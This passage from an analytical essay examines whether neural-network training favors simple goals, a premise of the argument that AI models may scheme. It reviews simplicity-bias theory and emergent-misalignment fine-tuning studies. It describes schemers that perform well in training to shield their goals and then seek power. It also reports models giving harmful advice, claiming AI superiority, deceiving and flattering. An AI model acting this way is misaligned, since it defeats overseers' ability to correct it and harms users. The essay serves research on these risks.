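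In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) objects to the comparison between the networks' prior and Solomonoff's in the published version of the Boolean work. Any rule for assigning probabilities corresponds to some code in which probable things have short names. So every computable learner has a simplicity bias according to some code, and approximates Solomonoff prediction given a suitable choice of universal machine. Sterkenburg accepts that the match with Lempel–Ziv complexity is interesting and possibly significant. But he regards it as one particular bias, which suits some kinds of data and not others, and sees little meaning in calling it a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. On this view, someone who argues that training favors simple goals needs to show that the goals differ in the particular kind of simplicity that networks favor. Nobody has written two motivations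 as strings that a file compressor could meaningfully compare.

### Simple functions can still be improbable

The relation that Mingard and colleagues use sets an upper limit on a function's probability, and this limit is lower for more complex functions. A simple function can still have a low probability.

For instance, suppose a goal that takes K bits has a probability of at most 2^(−K). If goal A takes 20 bits and goal B takes 30, A's probability is at most 2^(−20) and B's is at most 2^(−30). But suppose the architecture is poorly suited to A, so that A's probability is only 2^(−45), while B's is close to its limit. B is then more than 30,000 times as probable as A, although A is ten bits simpler.

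A commenter on Skalse's post points out that a feed-forward network cannot easily express some functions that take only a short loop in ordinary code. The commenter adds that polynomial fitting also satisfies the Levin bound, since a polynomial's description is short, yet it can generalize very badly. On this account, neural networks differ because they have fewer blind spots, meaning useful simple functions with almost no prior mass. The Levin bound doesn't explain this difference.

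The simplicity argument for scheming depends on the inference that training is likely to find the simplest goal in a large set. An upper limit on probability doesn't support that inference, because a simple goal can still be improbable. For example, "maximize hydrogen" could have a very short description in terms of the model's concepts, but training could still be unlikely to find it if the network has no easy way to make that concept guide its actions.

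### Does gradient descent choose by volume?

Prior mass describes networks before training. To use it to predict the result of training, we must also assume that gradient descent finds each function that fits the data about as often as random sampling would. Louis (2024) separates this assumption from the claim that random networks favor simple functions, which could be true even if the optimizer had a strong bias of its own.

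*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis (2021), compared how often stochastic gradient descent found each function with how often that function would appear among randomly sampled networks that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues reported that the two agreed to a first approximation for many datasets and architectures. The later Boolean experiments showed the same agreement. The researchers multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by a simple estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data, and the result predicted the main trends in what training produced for both the narrow and the wide starting distributions.

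Scherlis and Belrose call the general idea the volume hypothesis. Under its strongest form, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of ending at weights θ is proportional to ρ(θ)·exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the prior density and L the loss. They think this is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent with suitable added noise would sample this way, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary gradient descent also gets the small-scale distribution wrong.

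The loss u²/2 + v², which curves twice as steeply in v as in u, shows the small-scale problem. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, u shrinks as e^(−t) and v as e^(−2t). If many networks start with equal spreads in both directions, then at t = 5 the spread in u is about 150 times the spread in v, and the ratio keeps growing. In a distribution proportional to exp(−L), the ratio is only 1.4. Noise of equal strength in every direction would bring the ratio to 1.4, but the noise in real training is stronger in steep directions.

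Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer a weaker version, in which volume governs the choice between separate regions of low loss and not the position within one. For two such regions A and B,

log [Pr(A) / Pr(B)] = log [μ(A) / μ(B)] + log [D(A) / D(B)]

Here Pr is the probability that training ends in a region, μ is the region's share of the starting distribution, and D is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density there. Before training, D is 1 everywhere and the last term is zero. The strong hypothesis implies that the last term is still zero after training if A and B have the same loss. One weaker version requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term.

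Even if this weaker version is true of most comparisons, it might not be true of motivations. A density term of a hundred bits doesn't matter when volumes differ by millions of bits. But if two goals differ by only 12 bits of volume, a density term of 13 bits in the other direction reverses their order.

To test the hypothesis, Scherlis and Belrose trained a small image classifier with 3.4 million weights in two ways. One version had an extra term in its loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images, so it fitted the training data but generalized badly. As the hypothesis predicts, this "poisoned" network ended up with a smaller local volume than the normal one, even when they measured behavior only on clean training images, where the two networks were indistinguishable. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's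 at about 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images began to diverge.

This is encouraging for finding hidden differences between networks that act alike, and Scherlis and Belrose mention detecting scheming as a possible future use. But it is indirect evidence for the volume hypothesis, because it shows that a network which overfits occupies a smaller region, not that training reaches regions in proportion to their size. Scherlis and Belrose suggest testing that directly in future work by measuring how many starting points lead to each kind of network.

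The method is also far too imprecise to compare motivations. Its estimate for Pythia 31M is one in 10^(360 million), and individual samples in such estimates vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. A 50-bit advantage for the simplest schemer would change the result by only 15 orders of magnitude, which is too little to detect against that variation.

Some observations also count against treating training as sampling. In a reply to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one commenter cites networks trained on modular addition (addition on a clock face), some of which memorize their training examples even though a general solution exists. The commenter thinks nobody can explain this without distinguishing gradient descent from Bayesian sampling. Scherlis and Belrose themselves suggest that Adam and similar optimizers often generalize worse because they partly undo the architecture's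 bias toward simple functions. Adam also depends on the choice of coordinates, which is another reason to expect a nonzero density term.

### Skalse's polynomials

Skalse thinks gradient descent is close enough to Bayesian sampling, but denies that the learning coefficient λ explains which functions training favors. Singular learning theory proves that with enough data the posterior concentrates on weights with low λ. This implies that networks learn simple functions only if weights with low λ compute simple functions, which depends on how the architecture maps weights to functions.

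To show that it can fail, Skalse describes a learner with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is x = 1, y = 1. The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit it. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ, even though the constant seems simpler. To get x⁴, the last product must be zero, which happens whenever one of its five weights is zero, whatever the other four are. To get the constant, the same five weights must multiply to exactly 1.

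The conclusion is right, but the reason needs a correction. A product of different weights adds 1/2 to λ, regardless of how many weights it contains or whether its target is 0 or 1. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, λ is therefore 5/2 for both functions. The extra freedom instead increases the multiplicity m, which controls the logarithmic factor in the volume formula. The multiplicity is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The extra freedom also increases the prior mass, which is roughly 40 times as large for x⁴ as for the constant if every weight starts from a standard normal distribution and each coefficient may be off by 0.1.

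Skalse wanted a learner in which the function that most people would call more complex can have the lower learning coefficient, λ. The smaller learner f(x) = ax⁴ + b² has this property. Its λ is 3/4 at x⁴ and 1 at the constant, because b² hardly changes when b moves away from zero.

Daniel Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, largely agreed. He separates two puzzles about models with more weights than data. The first is how such models can generalize at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to solving. The second is why neural networks generalize well on natural data when other such models do not. He grants that the theory is far from solving this and that some readers of introductory posts had thought otherwise. The theory does narrow the second puzzle to why the quantities in its formula for the error, including λ, are low for real networks on real data.

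Other replies defend λ as a measure for neural networks specifically. In Skalse's learner, the ways of changing the weights without changing the function are much the same everywhere, but a relu network has some additional ways that exist only at particular functions. If the network draws a curve out of straight pieces and two neighboring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the function until it meets the next joint. A curve with fewer bends leaves more joints free to slide, and so has a lower λ. Similarly, when a network with four hidden units learns from data that a three-unit network produced, the spare unit adds more ways to change the weights without changing the function. In the formula of Cullen and colleagues, λ also falls when a solution uses fewer hidden units.

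Skalse accepted that the polynomials are artificial and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. The remaining criticism is that the theorems do not imply this link, so researchers must establish it by studying networks. Nobody has established it for goals. Doing so would require an argument that a network that wants coins forever needs machinery that leaves more weights free than the machinery for wanting coins in this episode.

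A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, questions whether λ determines even the Bayesian posterior at realistic amounts of data. The theory keeps the number of weights fixed while the data grow without limit. In a large network, its guarantee might in the worst case require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of weights. λ also depends on whether the loss is exactly flat. If the loss in some direction is w²/1,000,000, that direction adds a full 1/2 to λ. But with 10,000 data points, w can move by several units with almost no effect on the posterior, so the direction is effectively free.

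The post describes a matrix-factoring problem in which many directions are nearly but not exactly flat, and reports that the theory's prediction fails there wherever one draws the line between flat and curved. It still describes the experiments that estimate λ as valuable, but interprets the estimate as something like a heat capacity at finite temperature, not the exponent in the theorem. If so, comparing two goals by estimated λ would require separate evidence that the estimate predicts what training favors at the amount of data in question.

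### Random weights or a pretrained model?

Most of this evidence concerns networks that start from random weights. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict text. Developers then fine-tune them, often by reinforcement learning. If a motivation such as scheming forms during fine-tuning, the relevant starting point is the pretrained model.

In a small example, an agent's tendency to go to a place is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the place has a coin and x₂ is 1 if the place is the end of the level. In training the coin is always at the end, so both inputs are 1 there, and the loss is (a₁ + a₂ − 1)². Each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so a₁ − a₂ stays at its initial value.

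When the starting weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, half of the trained agents care more about coins and half care more about the end of the level. The volume hypothesis is exactly right here, because the training data do not constrain the difference between the weights, so training leaves the distribution of that difference unchanged. If pretraining has instead set the weights to a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 0, every fine-tuning run ends at 0.95 and 0.05, and the agent cares almost entirely about coins. The volume of weight space around each solution is the same as before, but it no longer affects the outcome.

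The formula with μ and D has the same problem. If fine-tuning always starts from one set of weights, the starting distribution is a single point, and almost every region of interest has μ = 0. A useful prior requires spreading that point out, for instance by adding random noise to the pretrained weights. The ranking then depends on the scale and shape of the noise, and there is no obvious choice for either. The actual randomness in fine-tuning comes from the order of the data and the responses the model samples, not from noise in the weights.

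In one idealized case the pretrained model does act as a prior. Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving away from its pretrained behavior, as measured by KL divergence. If the strength of the penalty is β and the model can represent any distribution over responses, the best compromise is

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where P₀(y) is the pretrained model's probability of response y and r(y) is the reward. Two responses with equal reward keep the ratio that pretraining gave them. This is a prior over responses, however. It helps to predict which of several rewarded behaviors will survive, but two goals that lead to the same responses in training make no difference to the formula.

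Carlsmith asks how many weights training must change before an existing concept guides behavior, which is closer to what fine-tuning requires. The answer depends on the pretrained model. A model trained on many stories about characters with some ambition may need only a small change to act on that ambition, even if networks with it are extremely rare among random ones. So a goal's simplicity relative to random weights can differ from its simplicity relative to the pretrained model, and the latter is more relevant to predicting what fine-tuning produces. Measuring it would mean comparing the dispositions learned by fine-tuned copies of one model.

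### When the path matters

Anyone using a measure that scores only finished networks assumes that the path training takes doesn't matter. Carlsmith is skeptical of this assumption, which is part of why he doubts that an agent trained on coins would end up wanting hydrogen. He notes that human goals have an understandable connection to reproductive fitness, and that evolution probably depends on its path too. In Brown and Young's mazes, swapping two stages of training could change an agent's preferences, which is direct evidence of path dependence in small agents.

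The argument for scheming also has an internal tension. A schemer is supposed to perform well in training partly to keep training from changing its goal. But if training selects so strongly for simplicity that the path doesn't matter, it will keep changing any goal that is not the simplest, however well the model performs. A model that knows its goal is even slightly more complicated than the simplest one therefore has little to gain by performing well. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's reply that a model with such a goal might still perform well because, as far as it can tell, its goal could be the one that training favors. That reason disappears once the model can tell that its goal is not the simplest.

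So the argument requires strong, prolonged pressure toward simplicity for training to select the simplest goal from a large set. But that pressure must be weak once the goal has formed if the model is to protect the goal by performing well. Both conditions can hold if the pressure acts early and then fades, or if the model already has the simplest goal when it begins to scheme. Either possibility is a claim about the course of training, and no score for a finished network can support such a claim.

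### Are there true goals for a simplicity bias to find?

One common explanation for simplicity bias is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a network that prefers simple functions predicts new data better. Carlsmith points out that this explanation does not easily extend to goals. Unless some form of moral realism is correct, there are no "true goals" that a model would represent more accurately by preferring simple ones. For training to favor simple goals anyway, the bias would have to carry over from learning facts, much as a person who thinks there are no moral facts might still prefer a simple morality out of a habit that works well in subjects where there are facts.

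Neural networks could have a general preference for simplicity that applies to goals as well as knowledge. The bias that Mingard and colleagues measured is present in random networks before they see any data, so it cannot depend on whether simplicity is useful for the task. If it comes from the way weights map to functions, it should affect the weights that encode a goal as much as those that encode knowledge of physics. Researchers have also kept the architectures that predict well, and may thereby have selected a preference for simplicity that applies everywhere.

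But the lack of a true answer does remove a source of evidence. When a network learns a simple law of physics, the architecture favors the simple law and the data rule out its rivals. If several goals earn the same reward, the data can't rule any of them out, so only the architecture's bias and the starting point remain. The success of neural networks at finding simple patterns in text and images therefore overstates how strongly they would favor simple goals, though nobody has measured by how much.

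## What happened when researchers compared two learned dispositions?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared two dispositions that copies of one language model learned when fine-tuned on the same examples of bad medical advice. One is to misbehave on any topic, and the other is to misbehave only on medical questions. The researchers could therefore ask which disposition needs the smaller change to the weights, and whether ordinary training produces that one.

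### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow field makes a model misbehave in unrelated ones. Betley, Tan and colleagues found it by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, as they report in *Emergent Misalignment*. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

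Training on bad advice is even more effective than training on bad code at making models broadly misaligned. Models trained on bad advice recommended unnecessary surgery as a way for doctors to earn more, or declared AI superior to people. Experts surveyed before the result came out failed to predict it.

Soligo and colleagues used about 6,000 harmless medical questions, each with a subtly wrong answer written by GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the experiment, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Another language model graded the answers.

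### Training the narrow version

Teaching a model to misbehave only on medical questions was surprisingly hard. The obvious method is to mix bad medical advice with good advice on other topics, but the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Reducing that share to a twelfth removed the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

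What worked was a penalty on changes elsewhere. The researchers had GPT-4o write parallel questions and answers in other fields, such as finance, and trained the model to minimize

loss on bad medical advice + β · (KL divergence from the original model on other topics)

With a large enough β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. A model trained with a smaller β could also give no misaligned answers to the general questions, but it became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change to its weights. It had learned the general disposition too weakly to affect its answers before the scaling. The models they went on to study did not become broadly misaligned when scaled up in this way.

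The researchers trained a narrow and a general version in each of three ways, always at layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

- **A steering vector** is a list of 5,120 numbers that the model adds to its internal activity at that layer.
- **A rank-1 adapter** leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of one column and one row of trainable numbers.
- **A rank-32 adapter** adds 32 such products, so W = W₀ + AB, where A has 32 columns and B has 32 rows.

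In online comments, Soligo reports similar results from adapters on all layers. A single adapter at layer 29, 30 or 31 could produce a weak narrow disposition even without the penalty.

### Efficiency, stability and reversion

A solution is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the weights. The researchers multiplied the change from fine-tuning, Δ, by various factors s, added the result to the original weights W₀, and recorded the training loss L(W₀ + sΔ) at each norm ‖sΔ‖. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's.

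Stability is how well a solution withstands noise. The researchers replaced the trained numbers x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random and at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, the noise turns x without changing its length. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y, which points about 37 degrees away from x. The narrow solution's loss rose faster with ε in all three set-ups.

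The researchers also continued training narrow models without the penalty, and the models reverted to the general disposition. This is some evidence against path dependence, since training reached the general solution both from the original model and from a model that had already learned the narrow one. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which restrains selected internal features during fine-tuning, reports that misalignment eventually returned as training continued, even with the restraint still in place.

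For a given norm, the general solution also changed the model's predictions on text like its pretraining data more than the narrow one did. Perhaps pretraining gave the model a concept of bad behavior that it uses widely, so a small change to that concept has large effects. In slides for a 2025 talk, Soligo and colleagues note that they did no pretraining experiments to test such ideas. They also say their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and have not been validated for prediction.

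### Does the norm measure simplicity?

Measuring efficiency or stability doesn't require choosing a programming language, but both measures depend on the architecture and on where the adapter is placed. They may also change when the same function is written with different weights, depending on how they are computed. For example, multiplying a rank-1 adapter's column by a constant and dividing its row by the same constant leaves the norm of their product unchanged, but would change a norm computed from the two separately. This rescaling cannot explain the result, because a steering vector has no factors to rescale and gave the same ranking as the adapters. Nor does the rescaling affect the stability test, provided the noise on each factor is proportional to that factor's length.

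The experiment does well at separating a disposition's complexity from that of the rest of the network. Hubinger had to assume that the other parts were equally complex, but here they are the same frozen weights, and the norm measures only what fine-tuning adds to them. In that respect, the norm resembles complexity conditional on the original model.

A norm is not a number of bits, however. One way to convert it is to assume a bell-curve prior centered on the original weights, with standard deviation σ. A change Δ then costs

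‖Δ‖² / (2σ² ln 2) bits

relative to no change at all. If the general solution had a norm of 1 and the narrow one a norm of 1.2, the difference would be about 32 bits with σ = 0.1 but only a third of a bit with σ = 1. The order is the same for every σ, but the strength of the preference depends on a number that nobody has measured. The formula also compares two points in weight space and ignores the volume around them, which is closer to what the stability test examines.

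### The two solutions don't fit the data equally well

The simplicity argument for scheming concerns goals that earn the same reward in training. The general solution, however, has a lower loss than the narrow one. This difference would push gradient descent toward the general solution even without any bias toward simplicity, and it could also explain the reversion.

*Patterning* (2026) explains that the learning coefficient λ decides between solutions with equal loss. These two solutions have different losses, however, and even a small difference in loss can outweigh a considerable difference in simplicity. The probability of a region is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), where n is the number of examples and L is the loss per example. With 6,000 examples, a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example multiplies the probability by e^60. A competing solution would need a λ lower by about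 7 to compensate.

The general solution's lower loss is surprising, since misbehaving on other topics can't help with medical questions. Edward Turner, one of the study's two lead researchers, suggested an explanation in an online comment. A narrow model has to identify a question as medical before it misbehaves. If it sometimes misses one, it gives the bad answer in the training data a tiny probability, which makes the loss for that example very large. In his account, one such rare miss adds more to the loss than many mildly wrong answers.

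For example, a general model might give every bad answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A narrow model might give 95% of the bad answers a probability of 0.6 and the remaining 5%, where its gate fails, a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is higher, at 0.83, even though its loss is lower on 19 questions out of 20.

Turner offered this as a hypothesis. One difficulty is that language models are good at recognizing medical questions, and a model could avoid most of the penalty by misbehaving whenever it was uncertain. An easy test would be to check whether the narrow model's extra loss comes from a few examples. If it does, part of the apparent difference in fit is really due to complexity, because the narrow solution needs a gate and a small adapter can't implement a reliable one.

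The penalty itself is another possible cause. It works against the medical training, so the narrow models in the experiment may not be the best possible ones. In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) instead produced a nearly narrow disposition by changing the data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on bad advice mixed with well-behaved answers to ordinary requests. They began half of these added requests with a sentence from a training prompt, so the model also saw good behavior in a medical setting. The resulting model gave bad advice on 98.6% of medical questions, compared with 98.3% without the additions, but its misaligned answers to general questions fell from 34.4% to 6.0%.

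So a fairly accurate gate need not make a model worse at the narrow task, at least when the model can learn from the data where the boundary lies. This is consistent with the finding that training favors the general solution when the data don't cover other topics, but makes it less likely that every narrow solution has a much higher loss.

In contrast, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the KL penalty prevented both narrow and broad misalignment. But they applied the penalty to the training examples themselves, where it directly counteracts the training, whereas Soligo and colleagues applied it only to other topics.

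### Do the measures predict what training does?

In this one case, the measures match the result of training, since the general solution is more efficient and more stable, and ordinary fine-tuning produces it. Both solutions are changes to a pretrained model, which is also the right starting point for predicting fine-tuning. But the researchers knew which solution training produces before they chose the measures, and one pair of dispositions can't show that a measure works in general.

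Later studies give mixed support. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other solutions by varying how the learning rate changes during training. None of the 29 schedules they tried gave better behavior on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is hard to avoid, though they tested only one model and one topic, financial advice.

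The timing of emergent misalignment fits this explanation less well. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became broadly misaligned in both of their runs. In the runs where broad misalignment appeared, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. If the general disposition were simply the easiest way to learn the task, it should appear while the model is learning, not afterward.

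It may be there earlier, in a form too weak for such tests to detect. Nadaf (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable. The same code presented as teaching material had a slightly smaller effect. This is weak evidence, because a first step on harmless chat data raised their probability at least as much.

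A study of weight decay raises a doubt about the norm. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers on the topic they had trained on, p_in, and on another topic, p_out. After a standard transformation of both rates, the points lay close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve, and β is now the slope. A lower slope means that bad behavior spreads less as the model learns it more thoroughly. If training favored the general disposition because of its small norm, stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, should make bad behavior spread more. But in a 14-billion-weight model, changing the weight decay altered the slope by at most 0.13, while training only the last three layers lowered it by a median of 0.28. Either the weight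 decay was too weak to matter, or the general solution has a small norm but training finds it for some other reason.

Measuring curvature gives yet another result. Nadaf found that, even before fine-tuning on bad advice, a small set of directions in the model's internal activity represents a reckless persona. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to none, while blocking random directions had no effect. The corresponding directions in weight space were about seven times as steep as random ones, as measured by a behavioral loss around the original model. None had the kind of flatness that would lower λ.

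Steepness here means that a small change in the weights has a large effect on behavior. This is why a disposition can have a small norm, but a sharpness measure would count it as complexity, so the two measures could rank two dispositions in opposite orders. Soligo and colleagues' stability test doesn't show whether they do, because it measures the training loss around the fine-tuned solution instead of behavior around the original model.

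Narrow misalignment can also arise without a penalty to keep it narrow. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples made four models misbehave on questions related to those examples, with little effect elsewhere. The general solution's advantage may therefore hold only when models are trained on plainly bad answers.

### How narrow is the narrow model?

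A score of 0% on general questions doesn't prove that a model's misbehavior is narrow. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data. In Mai and Kaczér's medical model, adding only ordinary well-behaved examples cut misaligned answers on general questions to 5.6%, but the rate rose to 58.2% when the user first mentioned a medical situation.

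The gate in such a model responds to the context of the conversation instead of the request. If a user mentions an illness and then asks how to make money, the model gives a misaligned answer about money. This disposition falls between the general and the narrow one, and standard questions cannot distinguish it from the narrow one. The scaling test that Soligo and colleagues used rules out a weak general disposition, but not necessarily one that appears only after a medical cue.

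The misalignment rates are sensitive to the length of questions and answers. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the test questions substantially changes how misaligned a model appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw misaligned models recover after about 40 good examples and then resist further bad training, but most of this effect disappeared once the good answers were no longer than the bad ones. The labels "narrow" and "general" depend on these tests, although a comparison of training losses does not.

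### Is general misalignment a single disposition?

Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad data represent misalignment in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 would be identical). Removing the direction found in one model from a second model made the second behave better. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment in three fine-tuned versions of a smaller model to attention heads, three of which were in the same places in all three versions.

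The similarity is weaker when the training data differ in format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared a model trained on medical advice with one trained on insecure code and found an average similarity of −0.04, or essentially none. Removing the code model's direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. Fine-tuned models also misbehaved less on questions further from their training data (average correlation −0.73), with distance measured using the original model's internal activity. A model told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

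On this evidence, the "general" disposition may be a tendency that weakens as inputs become less like the training data, rather than a switch to a new character. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with the same overall rate of misbehavior can differ greatly in how often they show each kind.

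Researchers also disagree about what the models learn. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on false but harmless answers, such as wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. Misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more obviously wrong. The same false fact usually caused less misalignment when the training data presented it as part of a coherent story, which the model came to believe. Bad medical advice is also false, so the general disposition might be closer to "say what you believe is untrue" than to "be evil". A measure of simplicity can't distinguish between these descriptions, because both refer to the same change in the weights.

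### Are these dispositions goals?

The standard tests of emergent misalignment collect single answers to questions, and a model can recommend a crime without working toward any outcome. Soligo and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as obvious, non-agentic and non-deceptive. To show that such a model has a goal, researchers would have to give it tasks with obstacles and see whether it works around them to reach a particular harmful result. The agents that ran to the corner of the maze where the cheese usually lay passed a test of this kind.

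The experiment is still relevant to goals because the two dispositions differ in scope. "Give bad advice on medical questions" adds a condition to "give bad advice", much as wanting coins in this episode adds a condition to wanting coins forever. In the medical experiment, the condition seems to add complexity in the network's weights, not only lines of code.

But removing the condition required no new abilities from the medical model, whereas a model that wants coins forever may have to plan much further ahead. A schemer also needs a condition, because it has to behave well in training and act differently when it has a real opportunity to gain power. If such a condition is complex to implement or unreliable, that counts against schemers. A schemer would need less added complexity if it worked out from its goal when to behave well, because it could use its existing reasoning abilities instead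 of a separate condition in its weights.
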